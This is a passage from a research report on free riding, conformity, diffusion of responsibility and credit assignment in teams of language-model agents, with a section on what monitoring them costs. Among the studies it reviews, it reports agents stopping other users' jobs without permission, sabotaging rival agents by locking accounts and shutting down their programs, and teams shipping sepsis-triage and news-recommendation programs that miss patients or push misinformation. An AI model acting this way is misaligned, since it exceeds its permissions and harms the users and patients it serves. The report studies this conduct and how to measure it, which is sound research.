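| Contributing more to a public good | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Making more effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Withdrawing more in the O-ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

Models that contributed more to a public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports, which suggests that such contributions do not measure a general willingness to work for a team.

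The O-ring game is the only one of the three with a consistent pattern. Kumar and colleagues interpret a large withdrawal as greedy use of a shared resource, but the rules make this doubtful. A player's withdrawal pays for the quality of that player's own work, and the game subtracts it from the player's payoff. If all ten players withdraw w, each group of five produces

1000 × (1 − w/20) × (w/10)⁵

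and both groups must produce at least 50 for anyone to get the reward of 20. If everyone withdraws 5, production is about 23 and they all fail. If everyone withdraws 6, it is about 54 and each player ends with 14. Withdrawing 10 also succeeds but leaves each player with only 10. A player who withdraws nothing avoids the cost and reduces their group's production to zero, much like the idle loader when efforts multiply. A low withdrawal may therefore be thrift or shirking, and the association with better reports doesn't show which.

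The estimates are probably also less certain than they appear. Each model has only one profile of behavior in the games, so there are 41 profiles to compare, however many reports the models write. The published equation has no term for remaining differences between models, and it treats 3,473 experimental conditions as separate evidence. Kumar and colleagues call the result a predictive association, not a cause.

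Their games do help check the 2025 result. Models that reason at length were not clearly more selfish than other models. On a scale from 0 (the best choice for the group) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), the estimated difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.11.

### When a model hears that others have answered

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether three language models loaf in groups as people do. Each model had to find an identification code by connecting three facts in a long computer log. The prompt also gave a wrong code as a preliminary guess. They told each model that up to five other models would check its answer. When they mentioned two or more checkers, they added that the checkers had all agreed on the wrong code. No checkers actually took part, and no agents exchanged messages.

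Adding one checker changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and background text, which suggests that the mere presence of others did not cause loafing. The large declines came with two checkers who supposedly agreed on the wrong code. GPT-5.4's accuracy then fell from 100% to 23% with background text from software problems, and from 100% to 43% with text from general research questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy never fell below 59%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected.

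GPT-5.4 recovered from 23% to 37% on the software texts as the number of checkers rose further. If models loafed more in larger groups, the figure should have kept falling. However, the mix of models named as checkers also changed.

GPT-5.4 had often done much of the work before giving the wrong answer. With five checkers, its responses on the software texts scored an average of 3.6 out of 5 for citing the three facts, even though only 37% of its final answers were correct. An agent that finds the evidence and then gives someone else's answer has saved little effort, so conformity explains this better than a motive to shirk. The model may also have been deferring to the checkers, because the prompt said they were there to correct its errors.

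One result looks more like loafing. When the background text came from conversations, describing a single checker who endorsed nothing reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of checkers from the effect of what they supposedly believed, because no prompt described one checker who endorsed the wrong code or two who had no opinion.

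The contribution of each extra agent can also fall without any agent working less. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much independent information a team's answers contain. If N agents' answers have a correlation of ρ with one another, the team is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. In debates between copies of a small model on hard arithmetic problems, the correlation was about 0.57 whatever the team's size. Thirty agents were therefore worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of agents could be worth more than 1.8. When agents reconsidered their own answers without seeing anyone else's, thirty were worth about six.

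The agents in the debates corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, so discussion helped them individually. The problem was that they ended up giving the same answers.

### Separate bugs and a shared program

Agents should be tempted to free-ride when dozens of them search for the same kind of thing, because each can rely on the others to find it. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search specific parts of the same projects.

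With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The coordinating agents also found flaws at a roughly constant rate and built tools for themselves.

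These results give no sign that working in a group made the agents less productive overall. They don't rule out free riding by some members, because Anthropic does not report how many flaws each agent found, and the total would look the same if ten agents had done nearly all the work.

In August 2026, Anthropic also reported on groups of 10 to 80 agents that had to depend on one another's work while spending 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code, and Opus 4.6 opened 980. That is about 11 or 12 per agent, but few became part of the game. Many conflicted with other proposals, and the agents abandoned them.

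The agents were busy but failed to coordinate. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both shared files and merged most of its work.

Clearer roles did not solve the problem here, unlike in Cursor's account. Anthropic tried assigning agents to specialized teams and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference, and the games were poor in every version. This may be because current models have poor taste in games, as Anthropic suggests. If so, better organization could help on a task more suited to them.

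Copies of a model also tend to do the same thing at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents competed for limited space in a job queue by submitting requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and only 117 jobs were accepted. The group would have done better if each agent had submitted far fewer requests.

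In another experiment, groups of agents failed in a way that human groups also do. Four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, while Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time.

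Anthropic notes that people make the same mistake, because their discussions concentrate on what everyone already knows. The models may not have learned it from people, though, since any group that gives a fact more weight each time someone mentions it will favor the facts that all its members know. An agent that doesn't mention a decisive fact contributes little, but it gains nothing by leaving the fact out.

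### Problems that belong to nobody

Agents that share a goal can each do their own part properly and still leave a problem between the parts unsolved. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders. All of them worked toward the same goals, and every agent in a team was a copy of the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each coder.

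One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. These goals were incompatible. In a test with 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the 95% goal. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

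The teams' programs caught fewer cases than single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap doesn't directly measure effort, because a program that treats fewer patients also saves money. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reported earlier that teams with a common goal found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

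Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the difference on this task to diffusion of responsibility. Compared with single agents, teams less often tested the complete program, noticed that it missed patients, or tried to correct it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviors. This may overstate how much the behaviors explain, because the language model that labeled them had access to the number of patients each program had missed, which could have influenced its labels.

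Changes to the instructions provide stronger evidence. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, the team's score rose by an average of 26 points, to about the level of a single agent. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Both instructions let coders fix problems in any part of the program, and neither changed what an agent could gain by holding back. A motive to shirk does not explain why making one agent responsible worked better than making all eight responsible.

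The pattern resembles the way bystanders in an emergency wait for someone else to act, so the agents may be imitating people. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that developers train agents to follow instructions closely and stay within their assigned task. A single agent's task is the whole program, but to a coder given one-eighth of the work, correcting someone else's part can look like overstepping.

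The explanation was weaker for a program that recommended news articles. With all five models, the teams' versions recommended more misinformation than the single agents' versions, by 3 to 17 percentage points, but the three behaviors consistently explained part of this difference only for Opus 4.7. Having one responsible coder did not fully solve the problem for every model. The most reliable arrangement combined that coder with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements.

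### One agent for each user

In Srinivasan's experiments, every agent had the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that each served a different user while drawing on a shared resource. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The table gives results for two models when the agents in a team could message one another.

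| Task and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running jobs on a shared computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Adding code before a deadline, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent patients into a full clinic, success rate | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

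In a fourth task, groups made a shared order or booking. The coordinator met one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

The clearest sign of free riding is in the computing task, where a smaller share of agents did anything at all in larger teams. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents hardly changed, going from 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet 5 and from 3.3 to 4 with GPT-5.6-sol.

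An idle agent was not free-riding, because each user had separate jobs and an agent that never acted gained nothing for its user when another agent's jobs finished. A selfish agent would have rushed to use the budget first. Some agents did behave more selfishly. GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader with no jobs of its own. Teams with a leader did better at every size, and teams of four and eight users even beat the coordinator when the leader was told to rank jobs by value. Each user still had a separate agent and separate jobs, so much of the loss came from having nobody to set priorities rather than from the division of goals.

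Results from the task of adding code before a deadline support this. Opus 5 teams reached about 97% of the best possible value once every agent knew the release manager's order of priorities, even without a leader. The agents were evidently willing to let more important work go ahead of their own users' work when they knew which work was more important.

To fit in an urgent patient at the clinic, an agent had to move someone else's routine appointment, then rebook and notify that person. Opus 5's agents often offered the urgent patient a later day instead. Among the cases they missed where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the agent handling the booking had all the facts 57% of the time. The agents may have been avoiding extra work, or they may have been reluctant to inconvenience another patient. Telling them to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers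 and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%, so any reluctance was weak enough for a few sentences of instruction to overcome.

The shared orders failed for a more mechanical reason. Agents could place an order before new messages reached them. In at least 94% of the orders and bookings that teams completed, someone had sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but the message had entered that agent's context before it acted in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. The order reflected the request in 73% of these runs, compared with 46% when they reran the same orders without the rule. Allowing only a leader to pay did not help.

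The coordinator had all the users' goals, but it also had all their information and sole control of the resource, so the comparison alone doesn't show how much harm divided goals do. The remedies suggest that much of the difficulty in these tasks, where reasonable compromises existed, came from priorities and communication.

Agents can also come into conflict when their goals leave no room for compromise. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon began sabotaging one another's work, for example by locking accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In some runs, an agent gave up its task rather than escalate the fight.

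## How accurately one module's contribution can be measured

Alchian and Demsetz assumed that finding out who contributed what to a joint output is expensive. This is less true of a team of language model agents, because a developer can record every message, go back to any point in the record, change one message and rerun the team from there. For some teams, the developer can therefore estimate a contribution as closely as they are willing to pay for.

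### Rerunning the team from one message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, used this idea to build a training method called C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation). A decision point in C3 is a place in a run where one agent writes one message. C3 works in five steps.

1. Freeze the current models and run the team on a task, recording each message and everything its author had read.
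2. At a decision point, have the same agent write several alternative messages from the same context.
3. Keep everything before that point, insert one of the alternatives, and let the remaining agents finish the task. Score the result. Each such rerun is a continuation, and an alternative may get several.
4. Average the scores for each alternative, then subtract the average score of the other alternatives.
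5. Use these differences as credits in an ordinary training step, and start again with the updated models.

Suppose a planning agent writes four alternative plans and the team carries out each plan four times, succeeding 3, 2, 2 and 1 times. The success rates are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The first plan's credit is its success rate minus the average of the other three, or 0.75 − 0.42 = 0.33. The middle two plans get 0 and the last gets −0.33. C3 leaves a plan's own score out of the average because a good plan would otherwise raise the standard it is judged against.

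COMA's critic answers much the same question by predicting what would have happened. C3 runs the alternative and observes the score.

### What the record has to contain

The credits are right on average only if the record contains everything that affects what follows. When the same new message is inserted, restarting the team from the recorded text must give the same probabilities for all later messages and the final score as restarting it from the complete state of the system. The teams that Chen and colleagues tested meet this condition because each agent reads only the question, some fixed instructions and earlier messages. Chen and colleagues call credit under this condition "exact", meaning that it has no systematic error, though a single estimate can still be far off.

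For agents that use tools, the record must also include what each tool returned, what the agents saved in memory, and how the system chose which agent would act next. If a tool behaves randomly, the developer can draw a new outcome with the same probabilities, which adds noise but no bias. The estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased when it depends on something outside the record, such as a website that has changed since the original run or a customer who has already received an email that restoring the text cannot unsend.

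Even a careful snapshot can omit information needed to reproduce a run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 mid-task states in a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They then restored each state and let a fixed script, instead of a language model, choose the actions. The snapshots matched the originals in every stored detail, but the restored runs diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots lacked the current position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Saving this position removed every divergence.

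C3 averages over random events such as tool failures, so it doesn't need to reproduce the same failures, but those events must be independent in each continuation. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, five copies of each state that started from the same random seed always agreed with one another, even when they all disagreed with the original run. Averaging over such copies would not average out the tool failures, and a developer who compared the copies only with one another would not notice the problem. None of the divergences changed a final grade in this test, but it used a script that retries failed calls, which is probably less affected by tool failures than most agents are.

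### How close the estimates come

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a team of two small language models, where one plans the solution to a mathematics problem and the other carries it out. They took 100 decision points with four alternative plans each and built a reference ranking from 16 new continuations of every plan. They measured how well other estimates matched this ranking with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones.

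With four continuations per plan, C3 reached 0.69. A learned critic reached 0.29 after training on 6,400 continuations from other decision points, and it still scored below C3 with up to four times as much data. The critic's main advantage is that it can judge a new plan without reruns. The critic tested was a small text model that read at most 1,024 tokens, so a larger one might do better.

A second set of 16 continuations matched the reference at 0.73, so C3 did almost as well with a quarter as many runs. A perfect ranking could score above 0.73 because the reference is noisy. Two plans that succeed 60% and 70% of the time will often come out in the wrong order over 16 runs. If this noise behaves like ordinary measurement error, a perfect ranking would match the reference at about √0.73, or 0.85. These figures leave out decision points where an estimate gave all four plans the same score.

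The variance of a credit due to chance is

σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

where n is the number of alternatives at the decision point, B is the total number of continuations spent there, and σ² is the variance of the final score when the team continues repeatedly from the same message. Each alternative gets B/n continuations, so its average score has a variance of σ²n/B. The average of the other n − 1 alternatives has a variance of σ²n/(B(n − 1)). The credit is the difference between these two averages, so their variances add up to the formula.

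In the example with four plans and 16 continuations, σ² is about 0.25 if a plan succeeds half the time. The variance of the credit estimate is then 0.083, so its typical error is 0.29, barely smaller than the best plan's credit of 0.33. Halving the error would take 64 continuations. For a given number of continuations, the variance is smallest with two alternatives, but C3 then evaluates only two messages.

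The formula has no term for the number of agents. Under a shared reward, variation in every other module adds noise. C3 removes the noise from earlier messages by holding them all fixed, but σ² still includes the later agents' variation. A pass-or-fail score keeps σ² at or below 0.25, but σ² could grow with every agent if the score added up the later agents' separate contributions.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the formula's prediction. Contributions were harder to measure in longer teams, mainly because the choice of message affected the result less. The table shows this for the first message in each run, with four alternatives and four continuations of each. The signal is the variance of the alternatives' true values, and the noise is the variance of a four-run average. Reliability is the rank correlation between credits from one half of the continuations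 and those from the other half.

| Team | Decision points | Signal | Noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents in a chain | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Three agents in a chain | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Two agents taking two turns each | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Five agents in a chain | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
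| Ten agents in a chain | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

For the team of ten, the two halves agreed about as well as two random orderings would. To match the reliability of the two-agent team, each half would need roughly a hundred continuations of every alternative instead of two. The low agreement may be due more to the first agent's job, which is only to restate the problem, than to the length of the chain. Chen and colleagues did not test more than ten decision points, while Moonshot's agent teams take up to 1,500 steps.

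The two-agent team scored 82.8% on MATH500 when trained with C3 and 74.5% when trained with MAGRPO, the stronger of two rival methods. MAGRPO gives every message in a run the same credit. The difference of 8.28 points is an average over five training runs of each method, with a 95% interval from 7.5 to 9.1, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, that experiment limited each message to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 scored 89.5%, MAGRPO scored 89.0% before its training broke down, and the untrained team scored 88.5%. Much of the 8-point gain may therefore have come from learning to fit a solution into a short message. C3 had a larger lead on AMC23, a harder competition test, where it scored 81.1% and the next best method scored 78.3%. These results with the longer limit come from only one training run of each method.

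### Leaving an agent out

A simpler way to measure an agent's contribution is to run the team without it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* does this with a method called CCPO, in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. This doesn't work for the Solver, because the team gives no answer without it, so CCPO trains the Solver on a mixture of the team's score and its solo score. Deshmukh and colleagues object that this kind of shortcut doesn't extend to longer chains in general.

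Under GRPO training, CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1 to 2.2 points. With 500 problems in the test, any one of these gains could be due to chance. On AMC23, where each problem counts for 2.5 points, three models gained 10 to 15 points over the shared reward and the fourth lost 12.5. Under another training method, one model scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500 with CCPO than with the shared reward.

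Leaving an agent out measures the value of its presence, which differs from the value of what it wrote. Suppose the Thinker writes a detailed plan half the time and a sketchy one otherwise. The team succeeds 80% of the time with the detailed plan and 60% with the sketchy one, and the Solver alone succeeds 50% of the time. Removing the Thinker gives the detailed plan a credit of +0.3 and the sketchy one +0.1. C3 compares each plan's success rate with the Thinker's average of 70%, which gives credits of +0.1 and −0.1. If the Solver alone succeeded 90% of the time, removal would give −0.1 and −0.3, so even the detailed plan would get a negative credit.

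Removal ranks the two plans correctly, because the two plans' credits differ by 0.2 under either method. Removal also adds the value of having a Thinker at all to both credits, and more runs don't reduce this amount. This is mostly harmless in training, because the added amount acts as a baseline and, like COMA's, leaves the average direction of training unchanged.

Using the Solver's solo score to credit the Thinker may also do little good. If all attempts at a question share one solo score, GRPO cancels that score when it subtracts the group average, so the Thinker gets the same signal as it would from a shared reward. If each attempt has its own solo run, the solo scores add only noise to that signal. CCPO also reshapes the credits before training, so the cancellation may be incomplete, but it is hard to see why better credit for the Thinker would explain the gains.

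The offset does matter to anyone comparing agents to decide which to retrain. Chen and colleagues replaced the first agent's message with an empty one at 150 decision points in a three-agent team. They singled out 52 points where the message strongly influenced the final answer and the alternatives differed in value. At these points the score changed by an average of 0.20 in either direction, although part of this is sampling error. The increases and decreases nearly canceled out, leaving an average loss of 0.02.

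*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its method, SHARP, as based on the Shapley value and gives the full formula. But SHARP computes only the effect of removing each worker once, by masking that worker's part of the run and subtracting the resulting score from the team's score. This can give a very different result from the Shapley value, as it did for the coder, tester and debugger.

SHARP also rewards the planning agent with a multiple of its workers' average credit, counting negative credits as zero. A planner that uses one helpful worker therefore gets four times as much of this reward as it would if it added three workers that change nothing. This discourages both pointless subagents and backups.

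SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering tests, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a planner-and-worker method that gives every agent the shared reward. On one of these tests, SHARP scored 50.76 with credits for both roles, 48.00 with credits for workers only and 47.60 with credits for the planner only, which suggests that the removal credits matter. The share of subagent calls that lowered the score fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share that raised it grew from 11.03% to 12.96%. About 83% of calls still made no difference when SHARP removed them.

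### Finding the responsible agent from the log

When a deployed system fails, its developer often has only the log and must guess what a rerun would have shown. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Shaokun Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for diagnosing failures from logs, with 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams. Three experts spent 84 hours deciding which agent and step caused each failure, by looking for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their cases.

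In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure gave a language model the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the step responsible went through the log one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. In the automatically generated teams, whose logs have at most ten steps, a random guess finds the right step 19% of the time.

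Results from 2026 are much better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had one model turn the log into a graph of which steps relied on which earlier ones. A second model then worked backward through the graph from the failure, checking the original log as it went. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, used fixed rules to pick out the steps that led to the final answer and gave them to a model in a single call.

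| Method and model | Logs | Correct answer supplied | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues, Opus 5 | Automatically generated teams | No | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Opus 5 | Hand-built team | No | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Both | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | Both | Yes | 66.3% | 46.7% |

Across both kinds of log combined, Bakish and colleagues' method identifies the right agent about 69% of the time and the right step about 47% of the time. This is about as good as Luo and colleagues' results, even though Luo's models were given the correct answer to each task.

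Only part of the progress comes from better models. When Bakish and colleagues grouped each agent's consecutive steps together, without adding any information, an older model, Sonnet 4, went from finding 21% of the steps it was looking for to 48%. Opus 5 gained only about two points from the same change, presumably because it could already follow the raw log.

Identifying the agent responsible for a failure remains much easier than finding the step where it went wrong, and a judge can name the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, reading whole logs from the hand-built team, named the right agent 59.8% of the time but found the right step only 6.9% of the time. Finding the step in long logs also remains hard. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, the best method in Luo and colleagues' comparison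 found the exact step 23.6% of the time and came within five steps 36.2% of the time.

The 12,326 labels in a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, should be more certain because its makers inserted the errors themselves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe their method as replaying the start of a run exactly and then adding one error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already find almost all of the errors in them, so most of the remaining difficulty comes from having several agents.

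Each of these failures is labeled with only one agent at fault, and accuracy drops sharply when there are several. On a benchmark with multiple faults, *AgentSoV* (2026) reports a method that ranked an agent at fault first 89.7% of the time but identified the exact set of agents at fault only 46.8% of the time. GPT-5.5, working step by step, scored 67.9% and 8.3% on the same two measures. Random guessing identifies the exact set 9.0% of the time.

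Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a log can never show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it, so any claim about a cause needs a rerun or an estimator checked against reruns. This seems right for individual failures. Luo and colleagues, for instance, have not tested whether correcting the steps they identify would make the runs succeed. But a developer who wants to know which agent to improve may need only a rough count of each agent's errors across many logs. In 2025, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested could already identify the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors in the hand-built team.

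### When either of two modules is enough

Perfect reruns do not always settle who deserves the credit. Suppose agents A and B both review a program with one serious bug, and a report from either is enough to get it fixed. Both report it, A first. The developer reruns the team with every combination of the two agents and finds that it fails only when both are missing. The developer now knows what the team would do in every case, but reasonable rules would still divide the credit differently.

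| Rule | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| Result lost if this agent is absent | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| All credit to whoever reported the bug first | 1 | 0 |

The removal credits add up to 0 although the team succeeded, whereas they add up to twice the output when efforts multiply. If A and B equal 1 for an agent that reports the bug and 0 for one that doesn't, the result is A + B − AB. The last term belongs to both agents, so no division is obviously right. Deshmukh and colleagues successfully estimated terms for pairs in a game where the result depends on how agents' choices combine, but estimating such a term doesn't settle how to divide it.

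The choice of rule depends on what the credit is for. Equal shares would suit a payment. Removal credit correctly tests whether the team can spare an agent, provided the developer removes one at a time. If reviewers A and B would each catch the same bug, both have a removal credit of 0. Once A is removed, B's credit rises to 1, so a developer who removes both will ship the bug.

For training, the credit should depend on what the other agent does. Suppose each reviewer independently finds the bug 90% of the time. The team then succeeds 100% of the time when A finds it, 90% when A misses it, and 99% overall. C3's credit for A is, on average, +0.01 for finding the bug and −0.09 for missing it. If reviewing carries an effort penalty of 0.1, A gains by stopping, because its review raises the success rate by only 0.09. B should then continue, since its review now raises the success rate by 0.9.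 A's stopping would be best for the team if the penalty accurately reflected the resources a review uses, even though A would look like a lazy agent.

Failures can have the same structure. Suppose a research agent supplies a wrong figure and an analyst applies a wrong formula to it, and either mistake alone would ruin the answer. Correcting only the figure and rerunning the analyst still produces a failure, and so does correcting only the formula, so by this test neither mistake was decisive. The definition in Who&When avoids the problem by assuming that fixing the first mistake makes later actions correct too. Under that definition, the research agent is at fault and the analyst is not, even though the analyst's formula would have ruined a correct figure. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer, even though its makers inserted only one error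 into each.

The same ambiguity affects the 83% of subagent calls that made no difference when SHARP removed them. Some were probably useless, while others may have done useful work that another call duplicated. A developer could tell these apart by removing calls two at a time, but ten calls make 45 pairs. Removing pairs would also miss work that three calls duplicated, because the score would change only when all three were gone.

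## What monitoring costs as the number of modules grows

A developer who can rerun a team can measure any module's contribution quite closely, but each rerun may take nearly as much work as doing the job again. How quickly this work grows with the number of modules depends on what the developer wants to know. The calculations in this section are original to this report except where a source is named, and most express the work as a number of full team runs.

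### Leaving modules out

The simplest experiment is to run the whole team once and then once without each module. This takes n + 1 runs for n modules, or 31 for a team of 30. But one run of each version is rarely enough. If the score is pass or fail and every version succeeds about half the time, the difference between two averages of m runs has a variance of 0.5/m. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 200 runs of each version, or 6,200 runs for 30 modules. For a fixed error, the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of modules.

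Computing exact Shapley values requires results for all 2ⁿ combinations of modules, more than a billion for a team of 30, so a developer would instead average over a random sample of the orders in which modules could join the team. Each order takes n runs, because modules are added one at a time and an empty team scores zero without a run, and it gives one estimate of every module's contribution. With a pass-or-fail score, each estimate is −1, 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 1, and averaging over 400 orders reduces the standard error to 0.05 or less. For 30 modules, that takes 12,000 runs.

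An error of 0.05 is too large for a very large team, however. The credits add up to the team's success rate, so the average credit among 1,000 modules is at most 0.001. Suppose the result involves no chance and changes from failure to success exactly once as the modules join. In a team of n modules, an average module then causes that change in one order out of n. Measuring its credit to within a quarter of its true value takes about 16n orders of n runs each, or 16n² runs. This comes to 14,400 runs for 30 modules and 16 million for 1,000. With sampling, the number of runs therefore grows with the square of the team's size rather than exponentially.

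### Rerunning every decision

C3 replaces one message at a time and lets the team finish from there. The computation it needs depends more on the number of decision points, K, than on the number of modules. With four alternatives and four continuations of each, every decision point needs 16 continuations. Each continuation repeats only what comes after the decision, which is about half of the run on average. The total is therefore 16 × K × ½, or about 8K full runs, which is about 80 for a team that writes ten messages (K = 10).

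Reusing the first part of the run saves training tokens. When Chen and colleagues trained a team of two agents with longer messages, C3 used 37% fewer tokens than MAPPO, a method that relies on a learned critic.

Deployed teams can be much larger. According to Zhang, Moonshot has reported up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.6, the successor to K2.5. If each step is treated as a decision point, crediting every decision in a single task would take 32,000 full runs, or 128 million steps. Doubling the length of the task would quadruple that total, because there would be twice as many decisions to check and each continuation would be twice as long.

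If each step writes 500 tokens and the developer pays $40 per million output tokens, the price in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), crediting ten messages costs $16 and crediting 4,000 steps costs about $2.6 million. Those figures are for one task, and training would involve many.

The figure of 8K assumes that every later step depends on the message that changed, but often only some do. Suppose 300 subagents work side by side for 13 steps each, after which the orchestrator spends 100 steps combining their results. A new message from one subagent can affect only the rest of that subagent's work and the orchestrator's 100 steps. A continuation then repeats about 106 steps instead of 2,000, and the total falls from 32,000 runs to about 1,700. A developer who knows which agents read which messages can avoid repeating the steps that a new message can't affect.

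The figure of 80 runs also depends on four continuations per alternative being enough. For the first message in Chen and colleagues' chain of ten agents, matching the reliability of a two-agent team would have taken roughly 200 continuations per alternative. If every message in the chain were that hard to judge, the total would be about 4,000 runs.

A fixed budget, by contrast, leaves less for each decision as runs get longer. Chen and colleagues give the example of eight continuations per task. If a task has five decision points, eight continuations are too few to try two alternatives at each, which is the minimum needed for a comparison.

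### Crediting a sample of decisions

The developer can instead credit a random fraction p of the decisions and multiply each credit by 1/p. If p is 1%, a decision with a true credit of 0.02 counts as 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and as 2 in the remaining case. The average is still 0.02, so sampling adds no bias. It does add noise. If x is the credit, the sampled version has a variance of

x²/p − x²

which is close to x²/p when p is small. If x is itself an uncertain estimate, x² stands for its average square in the first term, and the second term uses the square of its average. For the run of 4,000 steps, sampling 1% of decisions reduces the bill from 32,000 runs to 320, but the variance is about a hundred times as large.

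This saves work even though the developer would need a hundred such samples to recover the original accuracy, because a developer seldom needs to know the value of every step in one run. Training needs the average direction in which to change the modules, and the accuracy of an average depends mainly on how many decisions the developer checks, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one.

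Sampling also lets the developer spread checks over more tasks. Checking one random decision from a run takes about nine runs in total, one for the original and eight for the continuations. Checking all ten decisions in a ten-message run takes 81, or 8.1 per decision. Sampling therefore takes 11% more runs per decision, but ten checks cover ten different tasks instead of one. This is usually worth the extra runs because decisions in the same task tend to resemble one another.

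The poll analogy works best when all the agents share weights. If 300 subagents each have their own weights, each needs its own sample, so the total amount of monitoring again grows with the number of agents. Longer runs may also need larger samples because a typical decision in them matters less.

Some decisions matter far more than others, so a developer can have a judge that takes little compute read the log and choose which ones to rerun. This introduces no bias if every decision has some chance of being selected and the developer divides each selected decision's credit by that chance. Suppose only one of 1,000 decisions matters, with a credit of 0.5, and the developer can check about ten. Choosing them at random gives the credit estimate a variance of about 25. A judge might instead make a shortlist of ten decisions that includes the important one half the time.

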